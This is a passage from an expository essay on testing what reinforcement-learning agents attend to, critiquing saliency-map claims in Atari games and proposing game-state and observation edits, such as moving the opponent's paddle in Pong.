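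But chance may also help decide what an agent pursues when the coin is in the middle of a level, because training gave it no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. The test should show the person who has to use the agent which one it pursues. Chance is a reason to test several agents before making a claim about a training method, but it doesn't make the result for one agent less trustworthy.

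An unfamiliar frame doesn't by itself make a test unfair. A moved coin differs from a grey patch because the game determines what follows from the agent's choice. The agent either reaches the coin or runs past it, and the episode continues from there. An unfamiliar frame is a fair test of what an agent tracks if the game keeps the same rules and draws the frame in the usual way, and the agent could plausibly encounter that situation in use.

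| Edited frame | Same rules? | Drawn as usual? | Plausible in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: coin in the middle of a level | Yes | Yes | Yes, if new levels may put coins anywhere |
| Amidar: one segment already filled | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent may take over a game in progress |
| CoinRun: grey patch over the coin | Yes | No | No |
| Seaquest: a second submarine | No | No | No |

Witty and colleagues advise basing edits on the variation that researchers expect after deployment, which is close to the last condition. Their filled segment doesn't strictly meet that condition, because no ordinary Amidar game starts that way. They defend such states by arguing that an outside evaluator often can't know what an agent saw in training. Any reachable state may have come up, so only an unreachable one is certain to be new. That is a good reason to use the filled segment to test whether an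 agent can cope with novelty, but a weaker reason to expect the same failure in use.

Langosco and colleagues' end wall is also a borderline case, because they changed the rules to let the agent walk through it. An agent that had been seeking the wall might keep going past it just because it had never been on the far side of a wall. A level with a similar wall partway along, low enough to jump over, would be a fairer test.

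Researchers can sometimes separate the features without leaving the training levels. In Weltevrede and colleagues' maze, the background colour no longer matches the correct move when the agent is placed away from the best routes, in a position it could have walked to.

Researchers can also make the strange input familiar by training on it. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but raised accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Training an agent with random grey patches, much as Hausknecht and Stone trained theirs on a flickering screen, would teach it what to do when part of the screen is hidden. But it would be a different agent, so researchers couldn't use its maps to explain the one trained without patches.

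### What impossible frames can still establish

A grey patch is the right way to find out how agents A and B differ. The patched frame is direct evidence for the claim that 25 grey pixels raise B's logit for "up" by 1.5. Researchers who study how a network computes its output need such inputs, because ordinary frames may never vary two features separately. The finding holds for that network and that filler, and another agent with the same score may react differently.

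The difference between A and B matters in use if the screen or camera can fail. Suppose a fault turns 25 pixels in a corner grey while the ball is below the paddle, and the normal logits are 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0. A still presses "down". B's logit for "up" rises from 0.5 to 2.0, so B no longer prefers "down" to "up" and may start to miss the ball. Mud on a robot's lens could produce a frame that the game could never draw, so the patch is a realistic test for a robot. It is better to keep the patch in place for a whole run, because an agent may recover from a single bad frame.

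Tests of an agent's security against adversarial attacks should also allow impossible frames, because an attacker isn't limited to images that the game can draw. Witty and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which alter what an agent perceives but not the game's state, from their own edits. A security test also needs to search for the most damaging patch, since an agent that ignores a grey patch may still be misled by a patterned one.

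Claims such as "the agent ignores the ball" or "the agent is going for the coin" need different evidence, because they predict what the agent will do when the ball or the coin moves in the game. B's map was dark on the ball, but B would still have followed the ball to any height the game allows.

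## Do claims drawn from saliency maps hold up when the game itself is changed?

Agents A and B are hypothetical, so they show only that a saliency map can mislead. Atrey and colleagues examined how well real maps support the conclusions people draw from them. They surveyed the claims in published papers, then tested three claims by editing the state of two games.

### Forty-six claims, three tests

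A search of 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Together, these 11 papers made 46 claims.

| Kind of map | What it shows | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Gradient of the output for each pixel | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | Effect of blurring a patch | 11 | 9 | 1 |
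| Object | Effect of masking an object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | Weights from an attention layer inside the agent | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat a bright region as what the agent is focusing on. Forty also propose an explanation of its behaviour, but only three come with any additional experiment.

Two of the three tests are by Annasamy and Sycara (2019). Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and moved as it had before. They also turned a triangular formation of aliens upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. In the third test, Rupprecht and colleagues found that their Seaquest agent mostly suffocated. Atrey and colleagues describe this test as collecting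 more saliency samples, but the passage they quote is about watching the agent play, which is better evidence than more samples would be.

The figure of 3 in 46 depends on what counts as a separate claim. Seventeen of the 46 come from one paper by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), which comments on one frame after another. The share is still low if we count papers instead, as only two of the 11 tested a claim.

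Some of the claims would be hard to test as worded. One is that an agent playing the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its target. Another is that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy and shoots at it. Atrey and colleagues call the second claim unfalsifiable, because it's unclear what would count as evidence against a "misunderstanding". That seems too strong, because a researcher could place a diver and then an enemy in the same spot and count how often the agent shoots at each. If it shoots at enemies far more often, it can tell the two apart.

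### A template for claims that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

X is something in the scene that a person can name, such as the bricks. R is what the network has supposedly learned to compute from the pixels, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. The arrow marks an inference from the saliency map, not a logical implication. The template helps mainly because researchers who use it must name a behaviour, and others can then check whether the agent does it.

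To test a claim, they edit the game's state and make new saliency maps of the resulting frames. They argue that if the agent has learned to recognise an object in general, the saliency on that object should stay about the same after any edit that doesn't change what the object means. They measure saliency as the map's average brightness in a box around the object.

This requires knowing which edits leave the meaning alone, so they sort edits into three classes:

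| Class of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes by accident | Moving the player somewhere else |

Mirroring a Breakout wall preserves semantics for the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but not for the claim that it aims left.

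The table has no row for edits that change the concept on purpose, although Atrey and colleagues make such edits in two of their studies, by altering a score and by moving an enemy. These edits make the same changes as fat-hand edits and differ only in what the researcher intended.

### Does a Breakout agent aim for tunnels?

In Breakout, a ball that gets through a tunnel in the brick wall bounces between the ceiling and the top of the bricks, scoring quickly. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) listed digging such a tunnel at one end of the wall among DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

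Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for this strategy inside a DQN by grouping frames that produced similar internal activity. In some groups the agent was carving a tunnel on the left, and once play entered these groups, it stayed in them until the tunnel was complete. The agent's estimate of future reward rose as fewer bricks remained in the way.

Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be bright on their maps from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map was fairly dark at first, then brightened within 20 frames at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for the next 70. They called this a "tunneling mode". But this was only the critic's map, so the bright region may just mean the agent expected points from that side.

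In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed saliency maps through six Breakout training runs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides its output among the pixels. The maps first emphasised the ball, then the paddle as well, and finally the corners where tunnels form. The researchers took this as a clear sign of a strategy developing. They also studied an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Their argument about Breakout relies on the order in which the maps changed, not on an edit of this kind.

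*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin et al., 2019) suggests a simpler explanation for one of its agents. The agent might have no concept of a tunnel and just hit the ball wherever it had managed to hit it before. Everything above fits an agent that habitually hits the ball to one side about as well as it fits one that looks for tunnels.

To test whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels anywhere, Atrey and colleagues started from a frame with a tunnel that was bright on the saliency map. They mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. If the agent had learned this, the tunnel should have been just as bright in its new place, but the pattern did not carry over in either case. They also slid the wall sideways by different amounts, and the tunnel became dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Because the paddle was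 on the right in the original frame, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. The saliency still depended on where the tunnel was.

These results count against the idea that the region was bright on the saliency map simply because it was a tunnel. They don't show whether the agent aims at tunnels, because Atrey and colleagues never recorded where the ball went. Atrey and colleagues also don't explain how they filled the agent's frame stack after each edit, and a stack that mixed frames of the old wall with frames of the new one could have changed the saliency map by itself.

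Tosch and colleagues had tested where the ball goes in an earlier paper on Toybox, from 2018. They used two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, so that hitting that brick would complete a tunnel. They then measured how long the agent took to hit it, with 30 attempts per brick.

The median time to finish a nearly complete tunnel ranged from 17 steps to 400, depending on the brick, whereas an agent that aims at tunnels should finish one quickly wherever it is. Both agents sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. The less trained agent preferred the right side, and the other preferred the centre column. Tosch and colleagues described the test again in 2019 and reported that a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps cleared one central column very quickly. It took somewhat longer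 to clear the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left, and about equally long to clear all the rest.

Slow times could also mean that the agent aims badly. In another test from 2018, Tosch and colleagues left a single brick on the board, and the time to hit it also varied greatly with its position, with no obvious pattern. An agent that responds to tunnels but can't direct the ball would produce similar results. A useful control would time the same brick with its column intact. If removing the other bricks makes no difference, the agent isn't responding to the tunnel.

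Still, the claim describes a behaviour, hitting the ball towards a partly built tunnel, and these agents did that only where they usually hit the ball anyway. Agents clearly do dig tunnels, but the best explanation so far is that each one tends to send the ball to the same spot. That conclusion is tentative for the famous DQN, since Tosch and colleagues tested PPO agents, Atrey and colleagues used an agent trained with A2C, and Greydanus and colleagues' agent had a recurrent memory. None of these studies compared an agent's saliency maps of edited walls with where that same agent sent the ball.

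### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the on-screen score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player. This surprised Atrey and colleagues, because the score display doesn't affect what the player can do. They suggested that the agent might be using the score to navigate the board. The original game has no randomness, so an agent that repeats the same path sees the same scores in the same places and could learn which way to turn at each score.

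They altered the displayed score in four ways:

- **Reset:** set it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** set it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed:** pick a number from 0 to 200 and keep it there for the whole game.
- **Counting down:** start at 3,000 and subtract between 1 and 20 at every step.

They averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps of a game. All four edits changed how much reward the agent accumulated, typically because it died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly made it play worse. But the score's brightness on the object maps changed over time in almost the same way as in the unedited game.

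They then calculated, for each edit, how the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency:

| Edit to the score | Object maps | Blur maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues report four correlations for the object maps, ranging from 0.041 to 0.274. Only the correlation for the fixed score is statistically insignificant (p = 0.20), and the other three have p-values below 0.001. They write that all but one are insignificant, which contradicts their own p-values.

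The mistake doesn't make the saliency maps more credible, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The p-values are also hard to trust, since they appear to have been calculated as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent observations, although accumulated reward changes little from one step to the next. When an agent died early, the researchers froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps. Fixing both values this way may have produced some of the correlation.

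I would draw a more favourable conclusion about the maps than the paper's summary suggests.

 

The maps marked the score as important, and changing the score did affect the agent's play. But they couldn't show which changes would do the most harm. A map measures how much the output changes when the digits become unreadable, and this amount can stay the same even when different digits lead the agent to different actions.

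The study also does not confirm that the agent was using the score to navigate, because the researchers recorded reward and not the agent's paths. Some of the harm may have come from how strange the frames were, such as a score of 3,000 at the start of a game.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

When Atrey and colleagues watched the saliency maps, enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them.

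They first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's brightness with its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical). They then moved the salient enemies closer or farther away in the game and measured the brightness again. In the table, a negative correlation means nearer enemies are brighter.

| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
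|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 (p = 0.26) | −0.001 (p = 0.97) | −0.204 (p < 0.001) | −0.126 (p = 0.01) |
| 2 | −0.298 (p = 0.35) | 0.039 (p = 0.68) | −0.191 (p < 0.001) | 0.132 (p = 0.16) |
| 3 | 0.119 (p < 0.001) | −0.022 (p = 0.79) | −0.283 (p < 0.001) | −0.008 (p = 0.92) |
| 4 | −0.275 (p < 0.001) | −0.028 (p = 0.75) | −0.320 (p < 0.001) | 0.003 (p = 0.98) |
| 5 | 0.047 (p = 0.13) | −0.063 (p = 0.47) | −0.217 (p < 0.001) | 0.032 (p = 0.71) |

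The regression slopes for the object maps are also close to zero, between −0.008 and 0.004 in ordinary play and between −0.033 and 0.013 after the moves.

Two of the five correlations between brightness and distance in ordinary play are statistically significant, but in opposite directions, with enemy 4 brighter when it was near and enemy 3 brighter when it was far away. Atrey and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the object maps that brightness and distance are clearly uncorrelated. The −0.298 given for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, since a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below the reported 0.35.

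The blur maps, which the paper leaves to an appendix, contradict the conclusion more directly. On these maps, all five enemies were brighter when they were near the player, so the impression from watching was correct. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation almost disappeared, and only a weak one remained for enemy 1. The blur maps make a better case for editing the game than the object maps do, because they show a real correlation that was mostly due to something other than distance. For instance, enemies tend to be near the player at particular times and places, and either the time or the place could affect the map.

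(The paper also has a table for the Jacobian maps, but after the moves every slope, correlation and p-value in it is 0. A correlation of exactly 0 would have a p-value of 1, so these entries can't be the results of a regression.)

None of this shows whether the agent avoids enemies. Tosch and colleagues' tests from crowded starting states are more informative, because another agent trained with A2C died quickly in them once it could no longer jump.

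### How much the three studies can support

Atrey and colleagues used one training algorithm and two games. They say their choice of agent was arbitrary and that they wanted to demonstrate a method, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general. They also picked the three claims because the behaviour looked unusual or interesting, or was already popular, so the failures aren't evidence of how often such claims are wrong.

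Only the score study measured how the agent played. The brick and enemy studies measured whether saliency stays stable, on the assumption that a trained agent should treat equivalent scenes alike. But nothing in training would teach this to an agent that has always tunnelled on one side. Its saliency map of the original frame could be accurate, and the mistake would be in inferring "the agent aims at tunnels" from "this tunnel matters here".

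Editing the game doesn't remove the problems with saliency maps. The simulator draws each edited frame properly, but researchers then blur it, mask it or compute gradients with respect to it to make the new map. A change in saliency after an edit could therefore come from how the network responds to a blur in a new place. Measuring where the agent moves and how it scores avoids this problem.

### Later tests of the verdict

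Atrey and colleagues (ICLR 2020) concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. This has held up well as practical advice, though later results suggest that the predictions researchers get from exploring with these maps can be good.

Beylier and colleagues cite the survey's 7% figure as a reason to combine saliency maps with tests of behaviour. They trained ten agents on Breakout with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency for DQN and the related QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents did about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

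Here the maps correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable, and the unaffected controls make it less likely that any change of colour would have done the same damage. But the comparison is between only two groups of algorithms, which also differ in other ways. Recolouring also leaves every brick in place, so the result has no bearing on tunnels.

Their experiment with a custom two-ball Pong game comes closer to testing a goal. In one version agents earned reward only from the first ball, and in another they also earned it for hitting the second. The researchers gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this.

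Much of that result is predictable from the rewards alone, since they shape both the maps and the choices. More interestingly, agents rewarded only for the first ball still sometimes went for the second, which had kept some saliency on their maps. Someone who knew only the rewards would probably not have expected this.

Other researchers have focused on improving the maps. The benchmark by Huber and colleagues tests whether a map reflects the network, but not whether a claim about the game is true. Saulières relays the advice to first work out which kind of perturbation suits the task.

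In 2026, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* still endorsed the verdict and argued that the underlying problem is the lack of a known right answer to check explanations against. It rebuilds the Atari console so that gradients can trace a pixel on the screen back to the memory and program that produced it. The rebuilt console matches the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly in all 64 games tested. Because its workings are fully known, researchers can check whether an attribution method finds the right cause. The first demonstration only follows the path from the joystick to the screen. An agent playing on this console would still be a trained network with unknown workings, so claims about its goals would need tests of how it plays.

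## Does a Pong agent track the ball or the opponent's paddle?

In Atari Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball's height, even while the ball is travelling away, so the paddle is nearly always level with the ball. An agent could therefore play well by watching the ball or by copying the opponent's paddle, and it would earn the same reward during training either way.

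In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an agent tracking the opponent's paddle. Their SCoBot agents make decisions that people can read. They list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and feed these numbers to a decision tree. In one Pong frame, the action depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball.

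They describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had raised the same suspicion about a home-made Pong. One opponent in that game always tracked the ball, while another tracked it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random. Agents trained against the first opponent seemed to use its paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

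### How well the paddle gives away the ball

Delfosse and colleagues had a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) gives a lower figure, 0.84, from ten random games.

The difference between correlations of 0.996 and 0.84 matters a great deal for an agent that copies the opponent. If the ball spends equal time at every height of a court 156 pixels tall, the best straight-line estimate of its height from the opponent's paddle is typically off by about 4 pixels at a correlation of 0.996 and about 24 pixels at 0.84. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the agent would usually still hit the ball with an error of 4 pixels but would miss with an error of 24. The relevant correlation is the one while the ball is approaching the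 agent, which a single figure for whole games doesn't isolate.

The ball also flickers on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues suggest makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable thing to watch.

The same correlation misled a program designed to discover the game's rules. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) ran their program COMET on a recording of one person's game. It correctly found the memory cells for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. But it wrongly inferred that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, because the two speeds matched at almost every step. The researchers suggest changing the ball's speed in the game to expose the mistake.

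### Hiding the opponent, then stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents on two variants from HackAtari, the collection of games altered through the console's memory. In the first, the opponent is invisible but returns the ball exactly as before, so the variant works as an observation edit regardless of how the programmer hides the paddle.

In normal Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the image-based PPO agents averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2. When the opponent was invisible, both scored about as low as random play, which scores −20.7 in the normal game. DQN agents had similar drops. Dillies and colleagues show a frame in which a PPO agent chooses the correct action when it can see the opponent, but goes down and misses the ball when it can't.

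These agents had never played with only one paddle on the screen, so the unfamiliar image might have caused some of the drop in performance. An agent can win without seeing the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects a SCoBot receives, the SCoBot learned to play both versions. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes an agent with a more limited view that does about as well as a strong Pong agent that constantly checks the score and the opponent's paddle.

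The second variant keeps the opponent visible. After returning the ball it stands still, and it starts moving again only once the agent has hit the ball back. Blüml and colleagues tested six agents on it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN):

| Agent | Normal opponent | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
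| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA hardly changed, and its 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10). It may have learned to follow the ball, although it was already a weaker player than most of the others. Its network alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Blüml and colleagues' main text describes that network as more complex than the one the other agents use, but their appendix lists an IMPALA-style network for PPO too, and PPO was one of the five agents that began losing heavily.

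The stationary opponent doesn't seem to make the game harder. In the earlier HackAtari experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents fell from 16.0 in the normal game to −12.6 on this variant, but agents trained on the variant from the start scored 18.1. People lost badly in both versions, averaging −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 in the variant, so the PPO agents' score fell to about the human level. These human averages may come from as few as three people. In Blüml and colleagues' larger study, people's Pong scores also rose.

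The five agents that collapsed evidently depend on the opponent in some way, but scores alone don't show that they copy its paddle. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) offers another explanation, that a standard DQN agent perfects a shot this opponent can't return and plays worse when the opponent's behaviour changes. Such an agent might fail because the rallies are unfamiliar.

A score of −15, which is better than random play, also does not show that an agent was partly watching the ball. An agent that only copied the opponent's paddle would still catch the ball when the opponent returned it on a nearly level path and then stayed still, because the opponent's paddle would remain at about the right height.

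### The agent that watched its own paddle

Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps suggested that their Pong agent attended to almost nothing but its own paddle as the ball approached. Delfosse and colleagues' maps of PPO and DQN agents highlighted both paddles and the ball.

These results don't conflict, because they come from different agents, and an agent needs to know where its own paddle is whether it follows the ball or the opponent. The dark patches on the ball and the opponent are weak evidence because the agent had a memory and the two cues are redundant.

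Moving the opponent's paddle would distinguish the two explanations, though. An agent that copies the opponent would follow the paddle to its new position, while one using the learned series of actions that Greydanus and colleagues proposed would act as before. None of Blüml and colleagues' six agents was trained with A3C, the algorithm Greydanus and colleagues used for their agent, so the scores above don't show which explanation is right for that agent.

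Delfosse and colleagues say their results call the faithfulness of such maps into question. That criticism is a little too strong, because the maps highlighted the opponent's paddle and the paddle did matter. The mistake would be to infer from the maps that the agent was watching the opponent in order to hit the ball past it.

### Making the two cues disagree

A better test would record where the agent moves its paddle when the ball and the opponent indicate different directions. The researcher begins by writing down what each explanation predicts. Suppose the opponent has just hit the ball, which is now travelling towards the agent at height 80, measured downwards. The opponent's paddle is also at 80 and the agent's is at 100. (All the numbers in this test are invented, apart from the size of the paddle.)

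| Version of the rally | Opponent's paddle | Ball | If the agent follows the ball | If it copies the opponent | If it repeats a learned series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 | 80 | Up | Up | Up |
| Opponent moved down | 130 | 80 | Up | Down | Up |
| Opponent moved up | 30 | 80 | Up | Up | Up |
| Ball moved down | 80 | 130 | Down | Up | Up |

The second row is the main test. The third is a control, because it moves the paddle just as far but leaves all the predictions the same. If the agent changes its action there too, it is probably reacting to an oddly placed paddle rather than copying it. The last row distinguishes an agent that follows the ball from one that repeats a series of actions.

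The starting states should come from the agent's own games. Nearly level shots are best because a good player moves to the height at which the ball will arrive, which on these shots is close to the ball's current height. The set should include equal numbers of states where the correct move is up and where it is down, since otherwise an agent that simply prefers "up" would appear to follow the ball.

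The researcher saves the state, copies it, and changes only the opponent's paddle in one copy. In Atari Pong, this requires rewriting memory cell 21 at every frame, because otherwise the opponent goes back to following the ball. Both copies should use the same random seed, as in the branching method of Déletang and colleagues.

The researcher then keeps both copies running until the paddle's 50-pixel jump has left the frame stack. During those frames, both copies should receive the actions that the agent chose in the unedited rally. This keeps the ball and the agent's paddle in the same places in both copies, so only the opponent's paddle differs. If the shot is level, it is also fairly ordinary for the opponent's paddle to stay still, because it barely has to move to follow the ball.

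With a recurrent agent, it is safer to move the opponent's paddle to the wrong height at its normal speed, starting as soon as the paddle hits the ball.

The researcher can compare the agent's next action in each matched pair, using the probabilities of "up" and "down" for PPO and which of the two has the higher value for DQN. If moving the opponent down changes the agent's action from "up" to "down" in most pairs, and moving it up changes little, the opponent's position influences the agent's next move.

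One action doesn't show where the agent ends up, so each copy should then continue under the agent's control until the ball reaches its side. Let h be the height of the agent's paddle when the ball arrives in the unedited copy, and h′ its height in the copy where the opponent moved down by 50 pixels. Then

reliance on the opponent = (h′ − h) / 50

An agent that ignores the opponent scores 0, and one that copies it completely scores 1. If the agent's paddle arrives at 80 in the unedited rally and at 105 in the edited one, the result is 0.5. This agent uses both cues, but it still misses the ball by a wide margin because its paddle extends only 8 pixels either side of the centre. The game score would not distinguish it from an agent that copies the opponent completely.

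It would be sensible to run the test first on players whose cue is already known. A SCoBot that doesn't receive the opponent's position should score 0, and a short program that copies the opponent should score 1. Delfosse and colleagues also trained a SCoBot with an extra reward for staying level with the ball and report that it doesn't rely on the opponent. That agent would be a more interesting check because it can still see the opponent's paddle.

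### Separating the cue from the difficulty

Between the opponent's hit and the agent's, the opponent can't affect the ball. Moving its paddle in the simulator during that time changes only what the agent sees, so painting the paddle perfectly at the new position in the agent's observation would give the same result. Once the agent returns the ball, the results can differ, because moving the real paddle may keep the opponent from getting back in time, while painting a false one doesn't affect how well it plays.

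Over a whole game, a state edit therefore combines two effects. The agent may lose sight of a cue it relies on, and the opponent may become easier or harder to beat. Running both kinds of edit separates them. An observation edit shows the agent a paddle that stands still while the real opponent chases the ball. The researcher can also combine the edits, stopping the real opponent and painting a paddle that appears to chase the ball as usual. With the normal game and the ordinary state edit, this makes four conditions. These scores are invented:

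| | Opponent really plays as usual | Opponent really stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the usual moving paddle | 18 | 20 |
| Agent sees a paddle standing still | −14 | −12 |

The score falls by 32 points when only the picture changes (down either column) and rises by 2 when only the opponent's play changes (across either row). This agent relies on the moving paddle, and the stationary opponent is slightly easier to beat. Someone who ran only the state edit would see the score fall from 18 to −12 and couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

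Other results would mean other things (these scores are invented too):

| Normal game | Only the picture changes | Only the opponent's play changes | Both change | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | 19 | 19 | The agent hardly depends on the opponent at all |
| 18 | 17 | −11 | −12 | The agent doesn't need the cue, but the changed opponent is much harder to beat |
| 18 | 3 | 4 | −13 | The agent relies on the cue and the changed opponent is also harder |
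| 18 | 5 | 6 | 19 | The agent does badly only when the picture and the real opponent disagree |

The last pattern is the most likely to mislead. An agent that locates the ball by watching it may still look at the opponent to decide where to aim, which is good play rather than a shortcut. Such an agent would play badly when the image shows the opponent in the wrong place, but well when the opponent really stands still.

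The published variants cover part of this design. Making the opponent invisible changes only the picture, while making it stationary changes both the picture and the play. Agents did very badly in both variants, but those retrained against the stationary opponent did well, so losing the cue explains the failures much better than a harder game does. But hiding a paddle and stopping it change the picture in different ways, so the two scores don't belong in the same row of the design. None of the variants tests an opponent that stands still but appears to move.

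That condition is also awkward to produce because when the ball reaches the opponent's side, it may pass through the painted paddle or bounce off apparently empty space. The same happens when the researcher paints a stationary paddle over a moving one. Counting how often the agent catches the ball, particularly on the first approach after the edit, is therefore safer than relying on the final score.

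### Which edit for which question

If the concern is a fault in the screen or camera, the observation edit is the main test. A researcher could keep the strip where the opponent's paddle moves blacked out for whole games. An agent that copies the opponent would start missing balls that it can still see.

Without access to the game's variables, a researcher could edit the paddle in recorded frames and measure the agent's next action, but would need a learned simulator to continue the rally. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the learned simulators from five agents that play Pong well by having one separate PPO agent play inside each of them. The researchers looked for errors in whether the ball stays visible, how it moves and bounces, and how the game responds to actions, and their findings led them to concentrate on the ball. A learned simulator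 can evidently be good enough to train a strong player and still mishandle the ball, which would ruin this test because an agent can't track a ball that has disappeared.

| Question | Edit | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opponent's paddle affect the next action? | Either kind, if the game could draw the whole frame stack | Action probabilities or values in matched pairs |
| Does the agent keep following the ball through a rally? | State edit, followed by rollouts | The agent's paddle position and its catches |
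| Would it cope if part of the screen failed? | Observation edit, left in place for whole games | Catches and final score |
| What if there is no simulator? | Painted frames for the next action, and a learned simulator only to suggest what happens later | Changes in action, then a check in real play |
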